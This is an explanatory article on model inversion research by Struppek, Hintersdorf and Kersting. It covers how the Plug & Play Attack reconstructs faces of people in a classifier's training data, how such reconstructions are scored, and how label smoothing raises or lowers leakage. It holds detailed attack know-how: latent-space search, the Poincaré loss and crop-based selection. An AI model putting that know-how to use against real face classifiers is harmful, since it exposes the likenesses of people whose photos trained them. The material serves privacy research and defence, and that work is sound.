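# Dominik Hintersdorf's co-authored work on model inversion: Plug &amp; Play Attacks and label smoothing

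## What model inversion is and whose privacy it threatens

A model inversion attack uses a trained image classifier to generate pictures of what one class in its private training data looks like. When the classifier recognises faces, each class is a person, and a successful attack produces a likeness of someone whose photographs the attacker has never seen. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) showed in *Plug & Play Attacks* that an attacker can obtain such likenesses at high resolution with a ready-made image generator, without building a new one for each classifier. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) found in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* that label smoothing, a common training setting, makes a classifier leak more, and that reversing the setting's sign makes attacks fail far more often. A later attack recovered much of what this defence seemed to hide.

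Lukas Struppek is the first author of both papers and Dominik Hintersdorf the second. They worked in Kristian Kersting's machine learning group at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Hintersdorf describes his field as the privacy and security of deep learning systems. He defended his doctoral thesis on privacy risks in vision and multi-modal models in July 2025. Since 2025 he has been a senior research scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and he remains a researcher at the university.

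The work was funded by KISTRA, a German project on using AI for the early detection of crime, in which the Darmstadt group took part from July 2020 to the end of 2023. In the group's final report, the *Abschlussbericht*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2024) explain that police may sometimes have to train models on sensitive data, and that rules such as those on official secrecy still apply to that data afterwards. The group therefore had to attack common types of network to find out what information could be extracted from them, with a focus on generative model inversion. It developed the Plug & Play Attack with ZITiS, an agency that provides technical support to German security authorities, and intended to share its findings with ZITiS and the Federal Criminal Police Office. The report lists both papers among the project's results, along with several on membership inference, a related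 attack, most of which have Hintersdorf as first author.

### From prediction scores to a face

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a prediction score for each class. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A network trained to recognize three people might return 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, so its answer is the first person. Anyone who has a copy of the network can also compute gradients, which show how strongly and in which direction a score would change if each number in the calculation rose slightly. Developers use gradients during training to adjust the network's weights, the internal numbers that encode what it has learned. An attacker leaves the weights of the target model (the classifier under attack) unchanged and uses gradients to adjust the picture.

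A model inversion attack can threaten someone's privacy without reproducing a real photograph of them. In the 2022 paper, Struppek and colleagues separate the features that characterise a person, such as hair colour, wrinkles or the distance between the pupils, from incidental things like clothing and background. They define an ideal attack as one that produces images with the characteristic features of the chosen class, whatever the style of the images. They compare the attacker to a police sketch artist and the model to the witness, since a sketch can identify somebody without copying a photograph. The comparison also suggests that an attack can recover only part of a face from the model. A classifier only has to learn what distinguishes one person from the others in its training data, so it may never learn the rest of the face, and the attacker's image generator has to fill in what is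 missing.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the term more broadly in their survey, *Model Inversion Attacks*, and also count the recovery of actual training examples as inversion. They distinguish inversion from membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set.

To carry out the attack, someone picks a class c and a loss L, a number that falls as the score for c rises. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which here is simply the negative logarithm of the score: a score of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9, and a score of 0.98 a loss of about 0.02. The most direct attack looks for the image x with the lowest loss under the target model M:

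x̂ = argmin over x of L(M(x), c)

Matt Fredrikson and colleagues did roughly this in 2015, changing the pixels step by step along the gradient and using denoising and sharpening to clean up the image. The method worked on shallow networks with greyscale faces, but Struppek and colleagues write that direct optimisation "completely fails" on modern deep networks.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the search covers a vast range of possible images, hardly any of which resemble a photograph. The network was trained only on photographs, so its scores for everything else are unreliable. A search that can set every pixel freely soon finds a pattern that scores close to 1 but has no recognisable content. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Zhou and colleagues point out that denoising and sharpening cannot prevent this, because they carry almost no information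 about what a face looks like.

Yuheng Zhang and colleagues found a way round the problem in 2020. They first trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on public images. A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other: a generator turns a latent vector, which is a list of numbers, into an image, and a discriminator tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. The trained generator G then serves as an image prior, meaning that it keeps the attack's results looking like real pictures. The attacker now searches over latent vectors z:

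ẑ = argmin over z of L(M(G(z)), c)

In each round the generator produces an image, the target model scores it, and the attacker follows the gradient of the loss back through both networks to find a slightly better z. The reconstruction is the final image, G(ẑ). Zhang and colleagues added a discriminator-based penalty for unrealistic images, and could also use extra clues such as a blurred picture of the victim.

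Two attacks from 2021 improved on this but required tailoring. Si Chen and colleagues trained the GAN using the target model's scores, so each new target needed a new GAN, and Kuan-Chieh Wang and colleagues fitted a separate model for every class. These attacks worked on small images, and mostly with generators trained on pictures that closely resembled the target's training data. The three-stage Plug & Play Attack removes most of that tailoring.

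A generator guarantees a plausible face, but it may be the wrong person's. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that the target model scores close to 1.0 even though they lack the intended person's features. An attacker who does not know what the person looks like has no obvious way to spot the error.

### What the attacker needs

The standard setting assumes that the attacker has the model itself (white-box access) and so can run it without limit and compute gradients through it. The attacker also has to know the model's general domain, such as faces, and needs a generator for that domain or enough public images to train one. Knowing the rough style and size of the training images helps with the Plug & Play Attack, though an attacker could find workable settings by trial and error. The attacker does not need names or photographs of the people in the training data.

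White-box access is the most demanding of these conditions, and it rules out anyone who can only send pictures to an online service. Struppek and colleagues defend the assumption by citing hacks, data breaches and cloud providers who might turn malicious. Inversion is also possible with weaker access. Mostafa Kahla and colleagues inverted models in 2022 using only the predicted label, and Gyojin Han and colleagues also did it without gradients in 2023. By the time of the label smoothing paper, however, neither method had been shown to work on high-resolution images.

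The Darmstadt papers give two examples of people an inversion attack could harm. The first is a phone owner who uses face recognition to unlock the phone and approve payments. A thief who obtained only the recognition model, with no information about the owner, could use the attack to reveal the owner's face. The second example is the staff of a high-security building that checks them with a face recognition model. Someone who obtained that model could reconstruct the faces of the people allowed in and perhaps identify them.

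In both examples, someone still has to identify the person whose face the attack produces, a step the experiments do not cover. Both examples also assume a classifier with one class per person, whereas a face recognition system can compare lists of features instead. Hintersdorf and colleagues say in the KISTRA report that the attack can be extended to models trained on similarity, and cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that adapted it to such a case.

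### How researchers score a reconstruction

Since the target model can be fooled, its own scores are poor evidence of success. Researchers therefore train a second classifier, the evaluation model, on the same private images as the target. Top-1 attack accuracy is the share of reconstructed images that the evaluation model assigns to the intended class, while top-5 accuracy also counts images for which the intended class is among the five highest scores. In the label smoothing paper, Struppek and colleagues describe the evaluation model as a stand-in for a human judge. It is an imperfect one because it learned from the same images and may share some of the target's weaknesses. The 2022 paper ends with a call for measures that involve people.

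To compute feature distance, the researchers use FaceNet, a separately trained face recognition network that turns similar faces into similar lists of features. For each reconstruction, they find the nearest real training image of the intended person and measure the distance between the two feature lists, then average over all reconstructions. A lower average means the faces are more alike. For comparison, the 2022 paper gives baselines computed on the datasets themselves: 0.63 for FaceScrub and 0.66 for CelebA.

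Most of the results rest on two collections of face images, FaceScrub and CelebA. FaceScrub contains pictures of 530 actors and actresses, in equal numbers. CelebA covers 10,177 celebrities, of whom researchers by convention use the 1,000 with the most images. Blind guessing would give an attack accuracy of about 0.2 per cent on FaceScrub and 0.1 per cent on CelebA. The people in both are public figures, so the experiments put no secret photographs at risk, and "private training data" here means data that the simulated attacker does not use.

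### When the weights leave the building

Many developers give anyone white-box access to their models by publishing the weights for download. In *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, a survey of the consequences, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) call model inversion "a genuine threat" to the training data of open models. They accept that most attacks are possible to some extent without full access, but argue that knowing the weights and the architecture makes them considerably easier. They also stress that the leak lasts, because a model trained on a person's picture still contains information about it even after the person has it taken down from a website.

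One of their illustrations goes further than the evidence in the two inversion papers. They imagine an attacker using an open model that classifies hair or eye colour to generate faces that identify individuals in the training data. In such a model, a great many people share a class such as "brown hair", so an attack that recovers the features of the class would recover brown hair. The danger is best established for models with one class per person, as in the face experiments in both papers, because the features of a class are then those of a particular person.

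Hintersdorf and colleagues do not conclude that developers should keep models closed. Openness lets outsiders audit a model and report its flaws, and privacy attacks can help the people whose data went into it. The survey mentions Getty Images, which accuses Stability AI of training an image generator on its pictures without a licence; a privacy attack might help prove such a claim. A more recent study of language models, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), reaches a similarly mixed conclusion and suggests that publishing the weights but withholding the training data and pipeline may be the best compromise. That would not protect the people whose photos were used to train a face classifier, because a white-box attacker needs the weights, which would still be public.

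The General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous information, so whether a leaky model is also a legal problem in the EU depends on whether it counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because such data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model or obtains it through queries is insignificant, given all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB adds that data extracted from a model can be personal even when it is inaccurate, which weakens the objection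 that a reconstructed face is only an approximation.

In the opinion, the Board lists inversion by name among the attacks developers might test against, and cites both Fredrikson's 2015 paper and Zhang's 2020 paper. It expects that regulators may judge a public model differently from one that only employees can reach. It also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. The Board invites regulators to consider whether a developer used regularisation, meaning training methods that reduce overfitting, because it may make people harder to identify. In the Darmstadt findings, however, label smoothing, which is a regularisation method, increased leakage in its ordinary form. A regulator who applied this item mechanically could therefore favour the leakier model, although the Board says that no single item is conclusive and gives more weight to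 techniques designed for privacy.

The EU position has shifted since then. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) and opened it to public comment until 30 October. According to the law firm Sidley, in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft follows a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice and treats anonymity as relative, so the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. Once final, the guidelines are to replace a 2014 opinion whose criteria the EDPB used in its opinion on AI models. Under the relative approach, a face classifier's weights could be personal data for a company able to invert them and identify the faces, but anonymous for a company that can't.

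*Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (Privacy World, 2026) explains that the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation, would rewrite the definition of personal data to match the court's recent reading. In February the EDPB and the EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject that change. They argued that it departs from the court's case law and would significantly narrow what counts as personal data.

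## How Plug & Play Attacks reconstruct a face

By 2022, an attacker with a copy of a face classifier could search a generator's output for a face that the classifier scored highly, but the search often found the wrong face. Struppek and colleagues traced this to several causes and designed the parts of the Plug & Play Attack (PPA) to counter them.

One cause is distribution shift, a difference in style or content between the generator's training images and the target model's. The generator the researchers used most was trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 sharp Flickr portraits that show the whole head and the background. FaceScrub and CelebA contain mostly cropped faces at lower resolution. A classifier trained on such crops scores full portraits less reliably, which can misdirect the attack.

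Another cause is the search itself. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, so it can settle in a poor local minimum, a face that scores better than all similar faces but isn't the intended person. Escaping takes a large gradient, but cross-entropy, the usual loss, gives only a tiny one once the score is high. The face therefore changes mostly in the early rounds and often keeps features it happened to start with.

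Finally, classifiers are overconfident, so they can give the wrong face a score near 1.0. Struppek and colleagues produced three examples by feeding the target model images at the wrong scale, using cross-entropy, and taking steps that were too large. They picked the examples by hand, so the examples show that these failures happen but not how often.

### One public generator for many targets

PPA mainly uses StyleGAN2, a generator whose developers publish trained versions. The generator is trained without the target model, which supplies only scores and gradients during the attack, so an attacker can use the same generator against a different classifier without retraining. With one downloaded FFHQ generator, Struppek and colleagues attacked 13 FaceScrub classifiers of different designs and reached attack accuracies between 89.6 and 95.5 per cent. The same generator gave 73.1 to 83.0 per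 cent on three CelebA classifiers.

PPA also drops the discriminator-based penalty of Zhang's 2020 attack. A discriminator learns what the generator's training images look like, so its penalty pushes every result to look like them. This hurts the attack when the target's training images look different. In one test, restoring the discriminator cut attack accuracy from 93.95 to 79.4 per cent, even though the resulting images were slightly closer to the target's training photographs on a standard measure of image similarity.

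### From 2,000 random faces to 50

StyleGAN2's mapping network turns a random latent vector into an intermediate vector, and its synthesis network turns that into an image. Features are less entangled in the intermediate space, so changing the hair is less likely to alter the shape of the face. PPA therefore adjusts the intermediate vector. It changes only a few hundred numbers per image, far fewer than a direct search over pixels would.

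The attack first samples 2,000 latent vectors, or 5,000 for CelebA, which has more classes. The generator turns each vector into a face, and the target model scores both the face and its mirror image. For each targeted person, PPA keeps the 200 vectors with the highest average scores. The search benefits from this better starting point because early features tend to persist.

PPA then optimises each of the 200 vectors. In every round, the generator produces a face, and the attack crops it to the centre and shrinks it to the target model's input size. The centre crop removes much of the background and makes the portrait more like the target's training images. The attack then takes a random crop and passes it to the target model. Cropping and resizing are differentiable, so the attack can trace the gradient of the loss back through them to the intermediate vector. Because the random crop changes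 from round to round, the face has to score well in many slightly different versions, which discourages patterns that work only in one exact position.

Nearly all the optimised faces score close to 1.0, so the score alone can't separate good results from bad ones. PPA makes 100 random crops of each face, more severe than those used during the optimisation, and averages the target model's scores over them. It keeps the 50 faces with the highest averages. The idea comes from research on membership inference, which found that a model's predictions changed less under such alterations when the images came from its training data. Struppek and colleagues assumed that predictions would also be steadier for faces with the right features. For the misleading faces they had produced by hand, the score dropped from near 1.0 to almost zero when averaged over the crops. They also tried adding noise or adversarial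 changes instead of cropping, but neither selected better images.

### Why PPA replaces cross-entropy

A classifier computes its scores from logits, the raw numbers that it first produces for each class. For the intended class c, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is simply the score minus the target:

∂L/∂o_c = y_c − t_c

Here o_c is the logit, y_c the score and t_c the target, which is 1. At a score of 0.5 the gradient is −0.5, and at 0.99 it is −0.01. As the score approaches 1, the loss has less effect on the image.

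PPA uses the Poincaré loss instead, a measure of distance from hyperbolic geometry:

L = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

The vector u contains the logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The vector v has 0.9999 in the position of the intended class and 0 everywhere else, because a 1 would make the denominator zero. In this geometry, all points lie inside a ball of radius 1, and distances grow rapidly towards its edge, where the target v is almost located.

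For example, a classifier has three classes, and the attacker wants the first. One image produces the logits (4, −2, −2), and a later one produces (8, −1, −1). For the first image, u is (0.5, −0.25, −0.25), the fraction in the formula is about 6,000, and the loss is about 9.4. For the second image, u is (0.8, −0.1, −0.1), the fraction is about 1,760, and the loss is about 8.2.

| | Logits (4, −2, −2) | Logits (8, −1, −1) |
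|---|---|---|
| Score for the intended class | 0.995 | 0.9998 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Cross-entropy gradient | −0.005 | −0.0002 |
| Poincaré loss | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Poincaré gradient | −0.20 | −0.12 |

The gradients matter more here than the size of the losses, because adding a constant to a loss would not change the search. Between the two images, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks about twentyfold from an already tiny value, while the Poincaré gradient shrinks by less than half. The Poincaré gradient holds up better because its loss depends on the intended class's logit as a share of the total. That share is only half for the first image, although the score is already 99.5 per cent, so the loss still gives a direction to follow.

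Struppek and colleagues compared the losses on ten people and found the same pattern in the gradients that reached the images. From one badly chosen starting face, the cross-entropy search ended close to where it began, while the Poincaré search changed the features substantially. They found that larger steps didn't reliably improve the cross-entropy search. However, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) later beat the Poincaré loss with other losses and larger steps.

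### What the attack achieved in 2022

The researchers compared PPA with three earlier attacks: GMI (Yuheng Zhang and colleagues, 2020), KED (Si Chen and colleagues, 2021) and VMI (Kuan-Chieh Wang and colleagues, 2021). All four targeted a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, trained on FaceScrub.

| Attack | Attack accuracy | Feature distance | Training needed besides a general generator |
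|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | 88.5% | 0.74 | None |
| VMI | 61.6% | 0.95 | A model for every class |
| GMI | 13.1% | 1.26 | None |
| KED | 5.7% | 1.44 | A generator for every target model |

PPA took about five minutes on a single graphics processor to produce 200 images. The faster version of VMI took about 35 minutes to fit one class, and the slower version took two hours. At these rates, attacking all 530 people in FaceScrub would take about two days with PPA and almost two weeks with the faster VMI.

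The comparison covers only one target model, and it put some of the older attacks at a disadvantage. GMI and KED came with generators designed for 64 by 64 pixel images, and Struppek and colleagues had to add layers to enlarge the output to 256 by 256. That change could partly explain the two attacks' poor results, but it is probably not the main reason for GMI's. In *MIBench* (2024), a benchmark that ran many attacks at 64 by 64 pixels, GMI still reached only 15.3 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for PPA. VMI is the fairer comparison because it used the same StyleGAN2 generator as PPA, though Struppek's team ran only its faster version. A newer attack, PLGMI, beat PPA in *MIBench* and performed best among the attacks with white-box access.

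Struppek and colleagues also tested a much larger distribution shift, using a generator trained on MetFaces, which contains 1,336 faces from works of art. Attack accuracy was 73 to 80 per cent on FaceScrub but only 31 to 40 per cent on CelebA. The attack recovered characteristic features for some people but not others, which the researchers attribute to the lack of variety in MetFaces. Most of its faces have light skin, so the generator had few examples of other skin tones to learn from. *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (2024) introduced IF-GMI, an attack that also adjusts the generator's internal features, and reported some of its largest gains with the art-trained generator.

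To find out which parts of PPA mattered, the researchers removed or changed them one at a time in an attack on a larger FaceScrub classifier. The full attack reached 93.95 per cent accuracy. With cross-entropy in place of the Poincaré loss, it reached 76.0 per cent, even after they had tried several step sizes. Without the final selection, which discards three quarters of the images and leaves the rest unchanged, it reached 80.5 per cent. Matching the target's image format also mattered, as accuracy fell to 84.5 per cent without the centre crop and to 81.0 per cent when the images were too small. Random cropping during the optimisation contributed little, and the attack reached 92.5 per cent without it. Starting from randomly chosen vectors gave 90.3 per cent. Changing the generator made the biggest difference, with accuracy falling to 57.7 per cent with BigGAN, an older design that the researchers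 trained themselves without much tuning.

### Do the faces look like the right people?

All these accuracy figures depend on evaluation models. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that such models classify many faces as the intended person even when they don't resemble that person. They argue that these faces are Type I adversarial examples, images that differ clearly from the original but that a classifier still puts in the same class. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks that, like the target and evaluation models, are trained on similar data for the same task.

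To test this, Ho and colleagues collected PPA reconstructions that had failed an independent check of identity. The usual evaluation model, an Inception-v3 network, still assigned 89 per cent of them to the intended person, and a second network of a different design assigned 74 per cent. As a control, the researchers gave each of a set of ordinary FFHQ photographs a random FaceScrub name. The two networks matched the photographs to these names less than 1 per cent of the time.

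Adversarial features may not explain all of this large gap. An evaluation model has to assign every image to one of 530 people, with no option for "none of them". A reconstruction with the right hair and face shape may be closer to the intended person than to the other 529 without looking like the same individual. The random photographs had no such partial likeness. Whatever the cause of the gap, the evaluation model's classification is poor evidence that someone could recognise the person.

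Ho and colleagues propose replacing the evaluation model with a general-purpose AI model that can compare pictures, and they used Google's Gemini 2.0. They gave Gemini each reconstruction with four real photographs of the intended person and asked whether all the images showed the same individual. They instructed it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. On real FaceScrub photographs, it answered correctly for about 94 per cent of matching sets and 96 per cent of non-matching ones.

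The new measure gave much lower results for PPA. Across six FaceScrub classifiers, attack accuracy was 72 to 91 per cent when measured with the evaluation model and 27 to 47 per cent when measured with Gemini. The evaluation model's false-positive rate, meaning the share of Gemini-rejected images that it accepted, was between 70 and 90 per cent. For a ResNet-18, the evaluation model accepted 91.4 per cent of all reconstructions and Gemini accepted 28.4 per cent, so about seven in ten of the reported successes were wrong by Gemini's standard. The evaluation model accepted 94.6 per cent of the images that Gemini classified as matches and 90.1 per cent of the rest, so it barely distinguished good reconstructions from bad ones.

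Gemini also makes mistakes. Ho and colleagues asked four people to judge each of 300 reconstructions from several attacks, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95 per cent of the images that people accepted, but also 23 per cent of those they rejected. This check left out the images on which people disagreed, presumably the hardest ones. In another comparison with human judgement, the false-positive rate was 15.1 per cent for Gemini and 43.7 per cent for the usual method. Gemini was still more accurate by this measure, but the usual method's 43.7 per cent is well below its false-positive rates for PPA when Gemini was the judge.

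A related study from the same group found that the usual evaluation model can also understate an attack's success. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer questions about images in words, after training them to name the people in FaceScrub. With one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, human judges accepted 54 per cent of the reconstructions, compared with 32 per cent for the new measure and 13 per cent for the usual evaluation model. The usual method seems most likely to exaggerate success when the target is itself a classifier trained for the same task, as in the PPA experiments. Even then, the choice of evaluation model matters. When Smith and colleagues scored one set of PPA images with a second evaluation model, trained to resist adversarial examples, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 46.3 per cent on FaceScrub but rose from 45.9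 to 51.8 per cent on CelebA.

*DiffMI* (2025), which presents an attack on face recognition, argues that a match on recognition models not used in the attack is good evidence of real identity features and reflects what an impostor would want to achieve. This supports the feature distances in the 2022 paper more than the accuracy figures, because FaceNet was trained on a different set of photographs. With the FFHQ generator, PPA's distances on FaceScrub were around 0.7, close to the dataset's baseline of 0.63. But this comparison makes the attack look better than it is, because feature distance is measured only to the nearest real photograph, while the baseline is an average over all pairs of photographs of the same person, some taken at very different ages.

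The 88.5 per cent from 2022 is therefore best read as the rate at which a second classifier picked the intended person, the standard measure at the time. People would probably have recognised the face much less often. Ho and colleagues did not repeat the 2022 comparison with GMI, KED and VMI, so their study does not show how far PPA was ahead of those attacks in producing true likenesses. Even at a lower rate, the attack is not harmless. If Gemini's 28 per cent is roughly right, about 14 of the 50 images that PPA keeps for an average person would be fair likenesses, though the attacker would have to work out which ones.

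The results with the art-trained generator look the most doubtful. Ho and colleagues did not test PPA in that setting, but they tested IF-GMI, the later attack whose paper had reported large gains there. The evaluation model accepted 72.5 per cent of IF-GMI's reconstructions, while Gemini accepted 1.6 per cent. Gemini may reject painted-looking faces more often than a person would, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

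## How label smoothing raises or lowers the leakage

The Plug & Play experiments left the target model's training unchanged. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek and colleagues changed that training and measured what the same attack could then recover. They chose label smoothing because developers use it widely. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) lists gains from it in image classification, speech recognition and translation.

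The paper says that label smoothing's effect on privacy had "remained unexplored". That was true of model inversion, but the same three researchers had already found that label smoothing made membership inference more effective. In *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2021), they trained a network to recognise dog breeds and tried to pick out its training pictures by how confident it was about them. The attack ranked a random training picture above a random other picture 78.1 per cent of the time under ordinary training and 85.6 per cent of the time with label smoothing. An overconfident network gives high scores to nearly everything, so its training pictures don't stand out. Label smoothing reduced this overconfidence, which made the training pictures easier to identify.

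### Softer and harder targets

With hard labels, a classifier trains towards a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Label smoothing replaces this list of targets, y, with

y′ = (1 − α)y + α/C

where C is the number of classes and α is the smoothing factor. With three classes and α = 0.3, the targets (1, 0, 0) become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

The factor can also be negative. With α = −0.3, the targets become (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which no set of scores between 0 and 1 can match. Jiaheng Wei and colleagues proposed negative factors in 2022 for a different purpose. According to slides from the REAL Lab, a research group on responsible machine learning, negative factors help most when many of the training labels are wrong.

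The gradient for a class's logit is still the score minus the target, now p − y′, so training raises the logit while the score is below the target. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.91, and training lowers the logit once the score exceeds that. With α = −0.05, the target is 1.045. The gradient is still −0.045 when the score reaches 1, so training never stops pushing the network to be more confident.

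Such targets can make training unstable at the start. Struppek and colleagues therefore began with hard labels and phased the negative factor in gradually.

"Be Careful What You Smooth For" first tests label smoothing on a toy dataset of points on a plane, divided into three classes. The researchers trained small networks on it, then moved a point from one class until the network was more than 95 per cent confident that it belonged to another. Against the network trained with hard labels, this took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With a smoothing factor of α = 0.05, it took 3,113 steps but ended only 0.65 units away. With α = −0.05, the attack halted after 53 steps, just past the decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes.

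The positively smoothed network was confident only near its training points, so a search for high confidence had to move toward them. The negatively smoothed network was confident almost everywhere except at the boundary, so the search had nothing to guide it further. Letting every attack run for 5,000 steps gave similar results. The toy attack has no image generator, though, and a real attack searches a far larger space.

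### Results on faces

For the main experiments, the researchers trained ResNet-152 classifiers, much deeper than the ResNet-18 used in the 2022 comparison, and attacked each once with PPA. They kept the attack's settings fixed and changed only the smoothing factor in training.

They also compared negative smoothing with two existing defences, MID and BiDO. MID, from *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020), penalises a model when its predictions carry too much information about the input. Peng, Lan and colleagues object in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* (2022) that a classifier needs some of that information to work. In one of their tests of this kind of penalty, quadrupling its weight cut test accuracy from about 85 per cent to 0.15 per cent. Their own method, BiDO, penalises the network's inner layers for depending on the input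 but rewards them for depending on the correct label.

In addition to using attack accuracy and feature distance, Struppek and colleagues introduced the knowledge extraction score. They train a new classifier only on the reconstructions and measure how often it recognises the target model's real training images. If the reconstructions show what distinguishes one person from another, the new classifier should do well. The score does not depend on the evaluation model, but it may have one of the same weaknesses, because the new classifier can also learn to rely on patterns that people don't notice.

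| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Feature distance | Knowledge extraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Hard labels | 94.9% | 94.3% | 0.71 | 61.2% |
| FaceScrub | α = 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 0.63 | 71.0% |
| FaceScrub | α = −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 1.23 | 16.5% |
| FaceScrub | MID | 91.1% | 92.0% | 0.72 | 73.0% |
| FaceScrub | BiDO | 87.1% | 45.4% | 0.91 | 59.3% |
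| CelebA | Hard labels | 87.1% | 81.8% | 0.74 | 59.8% |
| CelebA | α = 0.1 | 95.1% | 92.9% | 0.61 | 66.1% |
| CelebA | α = −0.05 | 83.6% | 26.4% | 1.04 | 7.1% |
| CelebA | MID | 80.4% | 78.0% | 0.74 | 70.9% |
| CelebA | BiDO | 79.9% | 63.7% | 0.81 | 60.6% |

The effect of positive smoothing is visible in all three measures on CelebA. On FaceScrub, attack accuracy had little room to rise, so the effect is visible mainly in the other two measures. Larger positive factors of 0.2 and 0.3 added little there.

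Negative smoothing had a far bigger effect, which grew as the smoothing factor α became more negative. Attack accuracy on FaceScrub was 80.7 per cent at α = −0.005, 59.9 per cent at −0.01 and 14.3 per cent at −0.05. At −0.05, the classifier's own error rate also rose from 5.1 to 8.5 per cent.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, repeated the comparison with standard PPA. On a FaceScrub ResNet-152, they measured an attack accuracy of 16.0 per cent with negative smoothing and 88.2 per cent without any defence, which confirms the main result. Their figures for the rival defences were very different. MID reduced attack accuracy to 39.1 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent in the Darmstadt experiments, and BiDO reduced it only to 78.0 per cent. Both defences have settings that trade model accuracy for protection, so a single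 figure is weak evidence of how well either can work. Negative smoothing still had the lowest attack accuracy of the three, but its lead over MID was much smaller than in the 2024 paper.

Torp and colleagues also found that neither MID nor BiDO consistently reduced the dependence on the input, at least by BiDO's own measure. When they retuned BiDO so that it did reduce this dependence, the attack became slightly more successful.

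### What people saw

The user study is a useful check on the defence because an evaluation model can accept faces that people would reject. Struppek and colleagues took 150 people from each dataset and showed annotators five real photographs of each person next to three reconstructions, one from each defended model. Three annotators judged each case by picking the reconstruction that looked least like the person, and the majority choice was used.

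On CelebA, they picked the face from the negatively smoothed model in 71.5 per cent of cases, BiDO's in 18.3 per cent and MID's in 10.2 per cent. On FaceScrub, the shares were 47.8, 35.1 and 17.2 per cent. Three equally poor likenesses would each have received about a third of the choices, so the advantage over BiDO on FaceScrub was modest. The gap in attack accuracy on FaceScrub, as measured with the evaluation model, was much wider, at 14.3 per cent for the negatively smoothed model and 45.4 per cent for BiDO.

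The study ranks the defences but doesn't show how many of the faces a person would recognise, because even if all three reconstructions were excellent likenesses, one would still be the least similar. It also included no reconstructions from hard-label or positively smoothed models, so only automatic measures support the claim that positive smoothing increases leakage.

### Few photographs per person

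Positive smoothing made the most difference when the classifier had few images of each person to learn from. The researchers trained FaceScrub models on fixed numbers of images per person and measured these attack accuracies:

| Images per person | Hard labels | α = 0.1 | α = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.6% | 60.4% | 32.9% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 87.3% | 40.1% |
| 30 | 84.1% | 92.6% | 24.5% |
| 40 | 90.1% | 94.4% | 12.9% |
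| 50 | 89.2% | 94.5% | 18.9% |

Negative label smoothing reduces leakage least when there are few training images of each person. With ten images per person, it lowered attack accuracy by less than ten points on FaceScrub and by only three on CelebA, from 36.3 to 33.1 per cent. Ordinary label smoothing adds most to the leakage under the same conditions, although the attack is less successful there to begin with. An employer that trains an access system on a handful of photographs of each employee would be in this position.

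Higher accuracy is another possible explanation for these figures. With ten FaceScrub images per person, positive smoothing also raised test accuracy from 66.1 to 81.5 per cent, and a classifier that has learned more about each face has more information to leak, regardless of how it was trained.

In the paper's appendix, the researchers address this by comparing models of similar test accuracy. They trained new models with hard labels and with positive smoothing, stopping each when it reached the test accuracy of the negatively smoothed model. On FaceScrub, the positively smoothed model did not leak more than the hard-label model. Attack accuracy was 87.2 per cent for the positively smoothed model and 89.7 per cent for the hard-label model, and the positively smoothed model's reconstructions were slightly further from the real photographs. Struppek and colleagues point out that the positively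 smoothed model was exposed to far fewer images, because it reached the required accuracy after only 4 passes through the training data, while the hard-label model needed 19.

On CelebA, the positively smoothed model leaked more than the hard-label model, with an attack accuracy of 76.6 per cent against 69.4 per cent. But the two models were only loosely matched in test accuracy, at 86.8 and 84.0 per cent respectively. Their feature distances were almost the same, at 0.785 and 0.790. The comparison covers only 50 people per dataset.

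So it remains unclear whether positive smoothing increases leakage directly or mostly by producing a better classifier. Either way, a developer who turns it on and trains as usual gets a model that leaks more. The same comparison supports negative smoothing as a defence more firmly. Hard-label models with about the same test accuracy as the negatively smoothed ones had attack accuracies of 89.7 and 69.4 per cent, compared with 14.3 and 26.4 per cent for the negatively smoothed models, so lost accuracy can't explain most of the protection.

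### Why smoothing changes the attack

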